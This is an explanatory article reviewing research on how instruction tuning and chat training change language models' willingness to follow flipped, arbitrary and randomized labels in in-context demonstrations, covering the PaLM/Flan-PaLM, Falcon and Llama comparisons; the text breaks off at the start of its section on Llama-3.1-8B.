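# How instruction tuning and chat training affect a model's willingness to follow flipped and arbitrary labels in its prompt

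## Demonstrations, label words and instruction-tuned models

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who wants a model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable can train it further on thousands of labelled reviews. They can also give it a prompt containing a few labelled reviews followed by an unlabelled one, and let it continue the text. Each labelled review is a demonstration, and the unlabelled review is the query.

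Researchers often put wrong labels in demonstrations on purpose to find out what a model learns from them. In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) found that instruction-tuned models followed flipped labels less readily than the models they were tuned from, but mostly did better with arbitrary labels.

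### One prompt, four sets of labels

The table below shows the same four reviews and query with four kinds of labels. The last two rows give the answer a model would reach by relying only on the meaning of the label words, or only on the pattern in the demonstrations.

| Text | Normal | Flipped | Arbitrary | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a perfect ending | positive | negative | foo | negative |
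| Two hours I will never get back | negative | positive | bar | negative |
| The whole cast is superb | positive | negative | foo | positive |
| The plot makes no sense | negative | positive | bar | positive |
| Query: I left the cinema smiling | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer from label meaning* | positive | positive | none | positive |
| *Answer from the demonstrations* | positive | negative | foo | none |

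Wei and Zhou (2023), in a blog post also titled *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, describe these two ways a model can reach a correct answer. The first is to use the label prior, which is the model's tendency, before it reads any demonstration, to apply a label word according to its ordinary meaning. The model has already learned from ordinary text to associate "positive" with praise, so once the prompt makes it clear that the task is sentiment classification, it can label the query without using the pairings in the demonstrations. The second is to learn from the demonstrations which kind of review goes with which label, and apply that mapping to the query.

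There is also some evidence for the distinction inside the network. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models of three to four billion parameters label a query from foo/bar demonstrations. At each label, the model stores the class of the sentence before it. At the query, it compares the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copies the matching label. When the labels were ordinary words, components of the same types accounted for the part of the answer that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows word meaning came from outside this circuit.

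With normal labels the two sources agree, so a high score could come from either. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given an instruction but no demonstrations, correctly classified 90.4% of sentences on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Adding eight normal demonstrations raised its accuracy only to 92.5%.

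Flipped labels swap the two words in every demonstration, so that "positive" marks the hostile reviews. The demonstrations and the words' ordinary meanings then imply different answers to the query, and the model's answer shows which one it followed but not why. A model that labels a favorable review "positive" gets the same score whether it failed to work out the reversed mapping or worked it out and still gave more weight to the word's meaning.

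Arbitrary labels remove the influence of the label prior, because "foo" has no ordinary connection with praise. A model that scores above chance must therefore have learned the mapping from the demonstrations. However, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that even "0" leans towards negative, so they drew a fresh pairing of classes and symbols for every prompt. They also removed all wording that would name the task. Even with arbitrary labels, the model still needs to understand the inputs, for example by recognising praise in a review. Wei and colleagues checked this by replacing words in the inputs with other words. When every word was replaced, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. Success with foo and bar is therefore evidence that a model can attach new names to a distinction it already grasps, but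 not that it would apply a mapping that contradicts the labels' usual meanings.

Randomized labels give the demonstrations no consistent mapping from inputs to labels. A model that still labels the query correctly has recognised the task from the kind of text and the pair of label words, and has answered from its label prior. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition, and distinguish it from task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about ten points with eight randomly labelled examples. However, random labels cannot show whether a model can learn a new mapping, because the prompt doesn't contain one.

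Models that tolerate shuffled labels can still be swayed by the labels in a prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) replicated the finding that random labels do little harm, then gave six small models eight demonstrations that all carried one label, such as "cat". On queries that described a dog, accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% with a balanced set of labels. The identical labels formed a regular pattern, and the models followed it.

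In tasks with two labels, three of these settings differ only in the share of labels that are flipped. Wei and colleagues increased this share from none, which is the normal prompt, through half, which is equivalent to randomized labels, to all, which is the flipped prompt.

### From base model to chat model

A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it is well suited to a list of reviews and labels, where the natural continuation is another label. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

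Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on tasks phrased as instructions, together with the desired answers. The training objective is still to predict the next token, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes. Wei and Zhou give the example of a question about the sentiment of the sentence "This movie is great", with the answer "Positive". Some collections, including those that Wei and colleagues discuss, also put demonstrations into the training prompts. The label words keep their ordinary meaning in both kinds of item. Instruction tuning can thus give a model practice both at reading demonstrations and at using "positive" for praise, and either kind of practice would improve scores on normal prompts.

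The next stage trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of the model's outputs. The developer usually trains a separate reward model to predict their judgments, then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF after a supervised stage to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, with a loss much like that of ordinary supervised training.

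Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly released models, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the versions of the 7-billion-parameter chat model saved after each stage, all from the same base model, and other versions made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can use such releases to find the stage at which a behaviour changes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and found that the change came during supervised fine-tuning in the two models with such versions. A model called "instruction-tuned"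 may have had instruction tuning alone or the later stages as well, so a result about a model with instruction tuning alone need not hold for a current assistant.

Chat models are also trained with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. An experimenter can place demonstrations inside the user's turn or present them as bare text without the template, as with a base model. Liu found that instruction-tuned models, too, copied a uniform label when given bare text, losing 52 to 87 points. The chat template cut the loss to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but its effect varied between model families.

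### Two opposite ways to score flipped labels

Papers on flipped labels differ in which test labels they use to calculate accuracy. In their main results, Wei and colleagues score answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations falls below 50% accuracy. Other comparisons flip the test labels as well, so the same behaviour raises accuracy above 50%.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test sentences correctly when the demonstrations have normal labels. If those labels are flipped, and the model follows them perfectly while reading each sentence as before, it gives the reversed label on the 80 sentences it reads correctly. On the 20 it misreads, the misreading and the flip cancel out, so it gives the true label. It therefore scores 20% against the true labels and 80% against the flipped labels.

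| Behaviour with flipped demonstrations | Against true labels | Against flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the demonstrations on every sentence | 20% | 80% |
| Answers by label meaning on every sentence | 80% | 20% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

How far accuracy can fall through faithful flipping depends on the model's normal accuracy. A model with 60% normal accuracy could fall no lower than 40% this way, so a modest drop may reflect weak reading of the sentences rather than reliance on the usual meanings of the label words. The two scores also add up to 100% only if every answer is one of the two labels. Suppose the perfect follower answers "neutral" ten times, on eight sentences it would otherwise have read correctly and two it would have misread. It now scores 18% against the true labels and 72% against the flipped ones. Wei and colleagues report such answers, mostly from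 small models.

The comparison of flipped and arbitrary labels uses the flipped convention, so that a high score means in both cases that the model followed the demonstrations. Arbitrary labels were almost always easier to follow. For text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model, the gap on SST-2 was 74 points. This suggests that contradicting a word's meaning takes more than learning a mapping.

In Krishna Kumar's results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given eight flipped demonstrations, scored 47.4% on SST-2 against the true labels and 52.6% against the flipped ones. It would have scored near 7.5% against the true labels if it had followed the flipped labels completely, and near 92.5% if it had ignored them, so it was about halfway between. Krishna Kumar nonetheless concludes that models of this size cannot override label meanings, partly because his "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. That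 rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both when there are only two labels, so the rate is always zero and, unlike the 52.6%, is not evidence of whether the model can override label meanings.

Accuracy also doesn't show how close a decision was. Gao and Gao instead use the margin, which is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other, in nats (natural-log units). At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives one label about seven times the probability of the other. If flipped demonstrations cut the margin for "positive" from 4 nats to 0.5, the odds fall from about 55 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, but the model still answers "positive" and accuracy doesn't change.

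### The randomized-label result of 2022

Much of this work responds to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and computed each model's answers in two ways, for twelve set-ups in total. Their 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice tasks, though the two largest models were tested on only six. Each prompt contained sixteen demonstrations, with correct labels in one condition and labels drawn at random in the other. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all set-ups, on average by 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

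Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the proper labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the format. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning is defined strictly as capturing the pairing of inputs and labels, but that the models do learn if the definition includes adapting to the format and the kind of text.

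One of the six models, MetaICL, had been further trained on many tasks presented as demonstrations, a method related to instruction tuning. Random labels reduced its performance the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggested that such training teaches a model to use the simpler features of a prompt and ignore the pairing of inputs with labels.

Their own data included exceptions to the general result. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when the labels were random, and nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. Later work disputed the strict reading of the result. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied widely between datasets and setups. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023)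 found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the demonstrations.

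## The PaLM and Flan-PaLM experiment

The claim that instruction tuning makes a model less willing to follow flipped labels comes from one part of the study by Wei and colleagues. They compared PaLM, a family of Google base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, with Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of each. Both models in a pair have the same pretraining, so a difference between them should come from the tuning.

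By default, a prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a task with two labels. The researchers varied this number when they compared PaLM and Flan-PaLM on arbitrary labels. Each demonstration consisted of the word "Input" followed by a text, then the word "Output" followed by a label. No instruction described the task, though label phrases such as "Positive Sentiment" made the task clear. The researchers drew new demonstrations for each query and tested 100 queries per dataset.

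They used seven datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), SUBJ (opinions versus factual statements about films), QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates), FP (good and bad financial news), ETHOS (hate speech), RTE (whether one text entails another) and TREC (six types of question). They left TREC out of the flipped-label test because swapping works only with two labels, and RTE because its prompts were too long for PaLM. That leaves five datasets, but the paper describes its averages as covering six. The mismatch has little effect on the calculations below.

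### What happened with flipped and arbitrary labels

With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance on average. On every dataset, each Flan-PaLM model scored higher against the true labels than the PaLM model of the same size, so it followed the flipped labels less.

A little algebra turns these scores into rates of following. Suppose a model follows the demonstrations on a share *f* of queries, answers by label meaning on the rest, and reads the texts equally well in both cases. If its accuracy with normal labels is *A*, its accuracy with flipped labels is

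*f*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *f*)*A*.

A score of 50% then means that *f* is 0.5, for any *A* above 50%. A score of 31% means that *f* is 0.69 if the model makes no mistakes on normal prompts, and higher if it is less accurate. If we treat the datasets as one, the PaLM model that scored 31% followed the demonstrations on at least roughly 70% of queries, and Flan-PaLM followed them on at most half.

Better classification alone does not explain Flan-PaLM's higher score here. Instruction tuning tends to raise accuracy on ordinary prompts, but a better classifier that followed the flipped labels would have scored further below 50%.

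A model that follows flipped labels on at most half of the queries isn't necessarily ignoring the demonstrations. For example, a model whose accuracy dropped from 90% with normal labels to 55% with flipped labels would have followed the flipped labels on about 44% of queries. Wei and Zhou write in their blog post that the tuned models were "unable to override their prior knowledge", but this describes average accuracy that stayed above 50%. The models could still have overridden their prior knowledge on many individual queries.

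Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, however, when the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual ones. The advantage was clearest at the smallest size, where the tuned model led by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. People sometimes wrongly cite the study as showing that tuned models are worse at following arbitrary labels as well as flipped ones.

The effect of tuning on arbitrary-label accuracy varied widely around the average. Tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 28 points on SST-2 but lowered it by 23 on SUBJ. With one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model was probably answering with something other than "foo" or "bar", as Wei and colleagues suggest. The problem disappeared with two demonstrations per class.

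Across the model families in the study, larger models generally followed flipped labels more than smaller ones did and lost less accuracy when the labels were arbitrary. Wei and colleagues call both abilities emergent, meaning they appear only in large enough models.

### From the two results to a conclusion

Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the capacity to learn mappings and the use of semantic priors (the label prior), but strengthens the latter more. When labels are arbitrary, the model can learn the mapping only from the demonstrations, and tuning increased their influence. Yet when labels were flipped, tuning made the model rely more on label meaning relative to the demonstrations, so the influence of meaning must have grown by more.

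In a hypothetical example, the demonstrations contribute 3 nats before tuning and the label meaning contributes 2, so the model follows the flipped labels by a margin of 1 nat. If tuning raises the demonstrations' contribution to 3.5 nats and the meaning's to 4.5, the model answers by meaning, again by 1 nat, even though it has become better at learning mappings.

The subtraction works only if demonstrations influence the model as much in a flipped prompt as in an arbitrary one, and they might not. Accuracy scores can't rule out that the model gives demonstrations less weight only when they contradict the label words, which would produce both results without any change in the influence of the words' meaning.

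Even if the subtraction is right, it doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities the paper offers, that tuning "gives models more semantic priors" or that it makes them rely more on the priors they have. On QQP, for example, a base model may have only a vague idea of which question pairs count as duplicates, which would leave little for flipped labels to override. Tuning could teach it the distinction, and with it a new tendency to answer "Duplicate" for such pairs. Or the base model may already have known the distinction, and tuning made it rely on that knowledge more when the prompt's labels contradicted it.

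These two changes have different remedies. Wei and Zhou nonetheless keep only the second in their later summary post, where they write that tuning "must increase the extent to which models rely on semantic priors". The post reports no new experiment that would rule out the first.

### How much of this could be chance

The paper's discussion has no error bars, but we can estimate the uncertainty from the experiment's design. With 100 queries, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a single dataset's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Averaging over six datasets reduces the standard error to about 2 points, and averaging over five reduces it to 2.2. PaLM's 31% is 19 points below chance, which is more than eight standard errors. The draw of demonstrations isn't a serious concern either, because each query had its own set.

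The 9.6-point advantage with arbitrary labels has a standard error of about 2.9 points, counting the error in both averages, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15 points. So the advantage is probably real *on these datasets*. The paper also notes that Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-62B by 2 points on SST-2, but 100 queries are too few to establish a difference that small.

A general claim about instruction tuning needs a different calculation, because the datasets are then a small sample of possible tasks. Suppose that the 28-point gain on SST-2, the 23-point loss on SUBJ and the 9.6-point average gain all come from the same prompts, and that the average covers six datasets. The other four must then average a gain of about 13 points. Even if those four gains were identical, which would minimise the spread, the standard error across tasks would be 7 points, and the 95% interval for the average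 effect on tasks of this kind would run from about −8 to +27 points. Six datasets are therefore too few to show that tuning generally helps with arbitrary labels.

The flipped-label result is better supported, because it went in the same direction for every dataset and model size. The three sizes are not independent tests, so it is safer to count only the five datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in this direction about 3% of the time. None of these figures accounts for how the results might vary with a different tuning recipe, because the study used only one, at three model sizes.

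### Test tasks that the model had already practised

Flan-PaLM was trained on 1,836 tasks, some of which closely resemble the tests. According to *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), the tasks came mainly from three earlier collections, with some reasoning, dialogue and programming added. One of the three was the original Flan mixture of 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built that mixture from 62 datasets, grouped by type of task into clusters that include sentiment analysis, paraphrase and entailment. RTE is in the entailment cluster, and it also appears in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), another of the three collections.

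SUBJ is the clearest contrasting case. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the datasets that Flan's instruction tuning did not use.

| Dataset | Relation to Flan's tuning data | In the flipped test for PaLM? | Effect of tuning with arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Same type of task (sentiment) | Yes | Better, by 28 points at 8B |
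| QQP | Same type of task (paraphrase) | Yes | Better |
| FP | Same type of task (sentiment) | Yes | Not stated |
| ETHOS | Not established | Yes | Better |
| SUBJ | Not included | Yes | Worse, by 23 points at 8B |
| RTE | Included in two source collections | No | Better |
| TREC | Not established | No | Not stated |

The overlap matters most for the arbitrary-label result. Even when the labels are "foo" and "bar", a model has to recognise praise, and tuning on sentiment tasks trains it to do so. Flan-PaLM's gains with arbitrary labels may therefore come partly from knowing the tasks better, rather than from getting better at learning mappings in general. The table fits this reading. Three of the four datasets with a reported gain are of types that Flan trained on, and the only dataset known to be outside the mixture shows a large loss, although one dataset is weak evidence.

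Later results from Wei, Hou and colleagues are consistent with this. They gave Flan-PaLM arbitrary labels, without instructions, on eleven tasks from outside its tuning data. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2%, compared with 42.4% for random guessing, and the largest model reached 58.1%. They used only four demonstrations per class and did not report base PaLM's results on these prompts, so the figures don't show whether tuning helped or hurt. But they suggest that the smallest tuned model had very little general skill at learning arbitrary mappings.

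Overlap between the tuning and evaluation tasks could also explain the flipped-label result. If tuning repeatedly pairs praise with "positive", the model may resist a reversal on sentiment tasks in particular, and the result would reflect the label pairings it practiced. Overlap probably isn't the full explanation, because Flan-PaLM also followed flipped labels less than PaLM did on SUBJ, which was outside the tuning mixture. Wei, Hou and colleagues later saw Flan-PaLM fail with flipped labels on other tasks outside the mixture.

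But the results on SUBJ are hard to interpret. Models of every family and size followed flipped labels more readily on SUBJ than on any other dataset, for reasons Wei and colleagues could not identify. SUBJ is also the dataset on which the smallest Flan-PaLM model had become much worse at learning arbitrary labels after instruction tuning. That model may have followed the flipped mapping less only because it learned the mapping less well, without being more influenced by what the labels mean, so the subtraction argument does not hold for it on SUBJ.

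### An instruction-tuned model that did follow flipped labels

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is an apparent counterexample in the same paper. Wei and colleagues place it in the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family. Its accuracy against the true labels was 90.3% with normal labels in the prompt and 22.5% when all of them were flipped, so by the formula above it followed the demonstrations on about 84% of queries. No PaLM model's accuracy fell as low as 22.5%, although the PaLM averages cover slightly different datasets.

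Wei and Zhou's summary of the study attributes the same fall from 90% to 22.5% to code-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's Codex code models, so one of the two accounts must name the wrong model. The counterexample holds either way because, according to the paper's discussion of individual datasets, large models' sharp drop under flipped labels was strongest in the InstructGPT family and weaker in Codex and PaLM.

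So instruction tuning does not make it impossible for a model to follow flipped labels. The experiment can't show whether tuning made text-davinci-002 less willing to follow them, because that would require a comparison with the base model OpenAI built it from.

Wei and colleagues declined to compare the InstructGPT models with GPT-3, the obvious baseline. They could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two families, or even whether the base models were the same, and OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT models. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, never fell clearly below chance with flipped labels, so the comparison would suggest that tuning increased willingness to follow them, the opposite of the PaLM result.

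Their caution was justified, because with normal labels davinci did no better than guessing on QQP and RTE, while the largest InstructGPT model exceeded 80% on both. Davinci could hardly reverse answers that it could not give correctly. The gap between the families under flipped labels may reflect a stronger underlying model, different tuning, or both.

### Whether Flan can stand for instruction tuning

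This leaves three pairs of models as the study's evidence about the *effect* of tuning, and the tuned model in each pair was trained with the Flan recipe. Several features of that recipe could plausibly affect how a model treats labels.

- Some of Flan's training prompts contain demonstrations with ordinary labels. As Wei, Hou and colleagues point out, a model can often solve such a prompt from the instruction and the label words while ignoring the demonstrations.
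- For classification tasks, the 2021 version of Flan added a list of the permitted answers to the prompt. This is direct practice at choosing between label words by what they mean.
- Some templates run a task in reverse. In the sentiment datasets, for instance, Wei, Bosma and colleagues included prompts that ask the model to write a film review. Where such a prompt specifies the sentiment, it trains the link from the label word to the text as well as from the text to the label.

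Some other collections, such as T0's, had no demonstrations in their training prompts, while MetaICL's had demonstrations but no instructions. Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by tuning the same three-billion-parameter model, T5-XL, in several ways. When they removed the prompts with demonstrations from Flan's data, accuracy in tests that supplied demonstrations fell from 74.8% to 62.2% on familiar tasks and from 52.4% to 38.7% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. When the test prompts had no demonstrations, accuracy fell by only 1 and 3 points, respectively.

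Those tests used normal labels, so they don't directly measure how models handle flipped or arbitrary ones. But they show that two instruction-tuned versions of one base model can differ greatly in how well they use demonstrations. Flan-PaLM's gain with arbitrary labels may depend on the demonstrations included in its tuning. Wei and colleagues hint at this limit in the heading of their section on the experiment, which refers to "instruction tuning with exemplars", where "exemplars" means demonstrations.

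Flan also leaves out a later stage of a present-day assistant's training, tuning on human feedback. Longpre and colleagues excluded it deliberately, partly because feedback data were much harder to obtain publicly. They also note that such tuning had improved models on open-ended tasks at some cost to performance on traditional language tasks, the kind used for all the tests in this experiment. Tuning on feedback could therefore weaken, strengthen or reverse the difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, and the experiment didn't compare models with and without it.

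## Evidence from other instruction-tuned and chat models

The three PaLM pairs share one tuning recipe, so we can't tell from them whether models tuned in other ways are also less willing to follow flipped labels. The best test is to give the same prompts to a base model and to the tuned model made from it. Three more pairs allow this comparison, two from Falcon (a family of open models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and one from Llama-3.1-8B. A fourth pair, the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B that Gao and Gao examined, mostly helps explain why tuning changes this behavior. Results for tuned models without a base counterpart are weaker evidence, because a difference between two unrelated models may come from their pretraining.

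### Falcon and its Instruct versions

Kossen and colleagues compared Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B with their Instruct versions on nine classification tasks, alongside six LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models. They measured predictions at every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt, which for Falcon was 67 on SST-2 and 28 on a hate-speech dataset. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a single pass through a long prompt yields its prediction for every label.

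Besides accuracy, they recorded log-likelihood and entropy. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label that counts as correct. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, whichever label it favors. In the flipped condition, the flipped label counts as correct, so a model that follows the demonstrations completely scores no lower than it would with a normal prompt.

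The table gives the losses at the largest number of demonstrations, first in percentage points of accuracy and then in nats of log-likelihood.

| Model | SST-2, randomized | SST-2, flipped | Hate speech, randomized | Hate speech, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 6.8 / 0.20 | 49 / 0.48 | 7.6 / 0.06 | 20 / 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 3.6 / 0.13 | 63 / 0.70 | 2.0 / 0.03 | 42 / 0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 20.2 / 0.34 | 15 / 0.33 | 10.6 / 0.18 | 20 / 0.27 |
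| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 6.8 / 0.25 | 29 / 0.45 | 0.8 / 0.02 | 53 / 0.68 |

On both tasks and at both sizes, flipping the labels lowered the Instruct model's performance more than its base model's. The effect was in the same direction in the PaLM experiment, even though the developer, tuning data and scoring method were different.

The individual accuracy figures are imprecise. Each flipped result is an average of only 100 runs, with a standard error of 4 to 8 points in this table, so the 14-point difference on SST-2 at 7B is less than two standard errors. The pattern is clearer when averaged across tasks. On the five tasks in which the model labels a single text (SST-2, SUBJ, financial news, hate speech and AG News, which sorts articles into four topics), flipping the labels lowered the Instruct model's accuracy by an average of 13 more points at 7B and 12 more at 40B. If we treat the runs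 as independent, the standard error of each average is about 4 points.

A larger loss can also come from better classification. Suppose, as before, that a model has accuracy *A* on normal prompts and follows the flipped labels on a share *f* of queries. Its accuracy against the flipped labels falls short of *A* by

(1 − *f*)(2*A* − 1).

A tuned model that follows flipped labels as often as its base model will therefore lose more accuracy if it classifies the texts better. On SST-2 at 7B, a rise in normal accuracy from 85% to 95% would be enough to increase the loss from 49 points to 63. But this can't plausibly explain the result on hate speech at 40B, where the loss rose from 20 points to 53. For *f* to have stayed the same, the base model's normal accuracy would have to be 69% or less, even if the tuned model's were 100%.

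Log-likelihood has a different weakness, in that it penalizes confident errors heavily, and Kossen and colleagues note that the Instruct models were more certain than the base models on SST-2. On AG News, flipping the labels lowered log-likelihood by 1.38 nats in Falcon-7B and 2.29 in its Instruct version, while the drop in accuracy was only slightly larger in the Instruct version, at 71 points compared with 63. Most of the extra drop in log-likelihood probably reflects greater confidence in the wrong label, and only a little reflects a change in how often the model chose that label.

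Entropy is the least useful of the three measures for comparing the pairs, because a smaller rise doesn't mean that a model handled the flipped labels better. In the same AG News comparison, flipping raised the base model's entropy by 0.52 nats and the Instruct model's by only 0.22. The Instruct model gave the flipped labels less probability than the base model did, and stayed more certain of other answers.

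### Where the Falcon pairs agree less well

The one exception among the ten single-text comparisons is AG News at 40B, where flipping the labels lowered Falcon-40B's accuracy by 58 points and its Instruct version's by 49. AG News has four labels, which have no natural swap, so Kossen and colleagues replaced each label with the next one in a fixed order, so that world stories were labelled "sports", sports stories "business", and so on. This mapping is harder to learn than a swap, and every Falcon model lost about half its accuracy or more.

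The direction of instruction tuning's effect varies more on the four tasks that ask about a pair of texts. On pairs of medical questions that may mean the same thing, Falcon-7B scored 13 points lower with flipped labels than with normal ones, while Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 10 points higher. At 40B, the Instruct model lost more than the base model, dropping 45 points compared with 28. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, the Instruct model lost less than the base model at both sizes.

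The pair tasks are poor tests of flipping because the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on them even with normal labels. In MRPC, about two-thirds of the pairs are also paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 67% with normal labels and 33% with flipped ones. That 34-point drop would look like resistance to the flip, even though the model's answers didn't depend on the sentences. Falcon-40B lost 32 points on MRPC, close to what such a model would lose.

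With randomized labels, the ranking was the reverse of the one with flipped labels, and the Instruct models usually lost less than the base models. The difference was clearest on hate speech at 40B, where the base model lost 10.6 points and the Instruct model lost 0.8, a drop smaller than its standard error. On some tasks the two models lost about the same amount, roughly 22 points each on SUBJ at 40B and 10 each on financial news. Min and colleagues had found the same insensitivity to random labels in MetaICL.

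The two results are consistent. If a model relies less on how the prompt pairs texts with labels, its accuracy drops less when the labels are random, but more when they are flipped and answers are scored against the flipped labels. The model may rely less on the pairing because its prior associations with the label words outweigh it, or because it has become worse at learning the pairing from the prompt. Tests with flipped and randomized labels can't distinguish these explanations.

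### A task that pretraining could not have taught

Kossen and colleagues also built a task for which no model could have a useful label prior. They asked the models to identify the author of each of 109 Slack messages between two of the researchers, 58 by one and 51 by the other. The messages were private, so this pairing of names and writing styles could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Always naming the more frequent author would give 53% accuracy.

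Falcon-7B-Instruct was the only model that did not beat chance. Its base model did, as did Falcon-40B-Instruct. The labels were the writers' first names, which are almost unrelated to how a person writes, so this resembles a test with arbitrary labels. Tuning had on average helped the smallest Flan-PaLM model in such tests, but the smallest Falcon model lost an ability that its base version had.

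This is one failure on one small dataset, but it affects how to interpret the other Falcon-7B results. If tuning damaged the 7B model's ability to learn a new mapping, that alone could explain some of its extra loss with flipped labels. This explanation is less plausible at 40B, where the Instruct model learned the author task and still lost more from flipping on SST-2 and hate speech.

As a check on the flipped-label results, Kossen and colleagues also swapped the two authors' names in the author task's prompts for LLaMA-2 models, and accuracy hardly changed. Flipping labels lowers accuracy mainly when the model already associates each label with a certain kind of text.

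Kossen and colleagues tested arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" on the ordinary tasks and found that models learned them faster than flipped labels but more slowly than normal ones. Their summary statistics, however, cover only the randomized and flipped conditions. The Falcon pairs therefore give good support to the Flan-PaLM finding that instruction tuning makes models more resistant to flipped labels, but little support to the finding that it helps them learn arbitrary ones.

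### The dispute over small and large models

Kossen and colleagues say their results do not support Wei and colleagues' claims that large models can override their prior knowledge in context and that small models do not change their predictions when they see flipped labels.

The second claim has a clear counterexample. On SUBJ, LLaMA-2-7B did as well with flipped labels as with normal ones (3 points better, with a standard error of 4). Randomizing the labels lowered its performance by 40 points, so it was using them. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn a reversed mapping completely, at least on this dataset. SUBJ may not be typical, since it was also the dataset on which Wei and colleagues' models followed flipped labels most readily.

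On the first claim, the two groups mostly apply different standards. Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its prior knowledge when its accuracy against the true labels falls well below chance. LLaMA-2-70B easily meets this standard. Its accuracy on flipped labels was only 2 points lower than on normal labels for SST-2, and no lower for hate speech. Kossen and colleagues ask whether the flipped mapping ever becomes as easy for the model as the normal one, and found that it did not. Even with up to 140 demonstrations, LLaMA-2-70B was less certain of its answers on SST-2 with flipped labels than with normal ones, by 0.17 nats of entropy. The learning curves had flattened by then, so more demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap, and it persisted even when the prompt told the model about the swap. Both descriptions are accurate, because a large model can usually output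 the flipped label while still giving some weight to what the word means.

To check whether models can produce a flipped label at all, Kossen and colleagues also put the query, with its flipped label, among ten SST-2 demonstrations. One copy improved accuracy, but not to 100%. With four copies, the models gave the flipped label every time. So models can produce a label that contradicts the meaning of the words when the prompt contains the exact answer often enough.

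Their summary of Wei and colleagues mistakenly says that instruction-tuned models did worse with replacement labels, a term that in their own paper covers both flipped and arbitrary labels. Wei and colleagues found this only for flipped labels.

Kossen and colleagues list the lack of RLHF-trained models in their tests as a limitation. The Falcon pairs therefore extend the finding to a second kind of instruction tuning, but not to the more extensive training that chat assistants now receive.

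### Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning

The third pair is closer to a current assistant because Meta applied both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Krishna Kumar tested it, its base model and six other models on eight tasks. The eight models ranged from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Prompts contained one, two, four or eight demonstrations.

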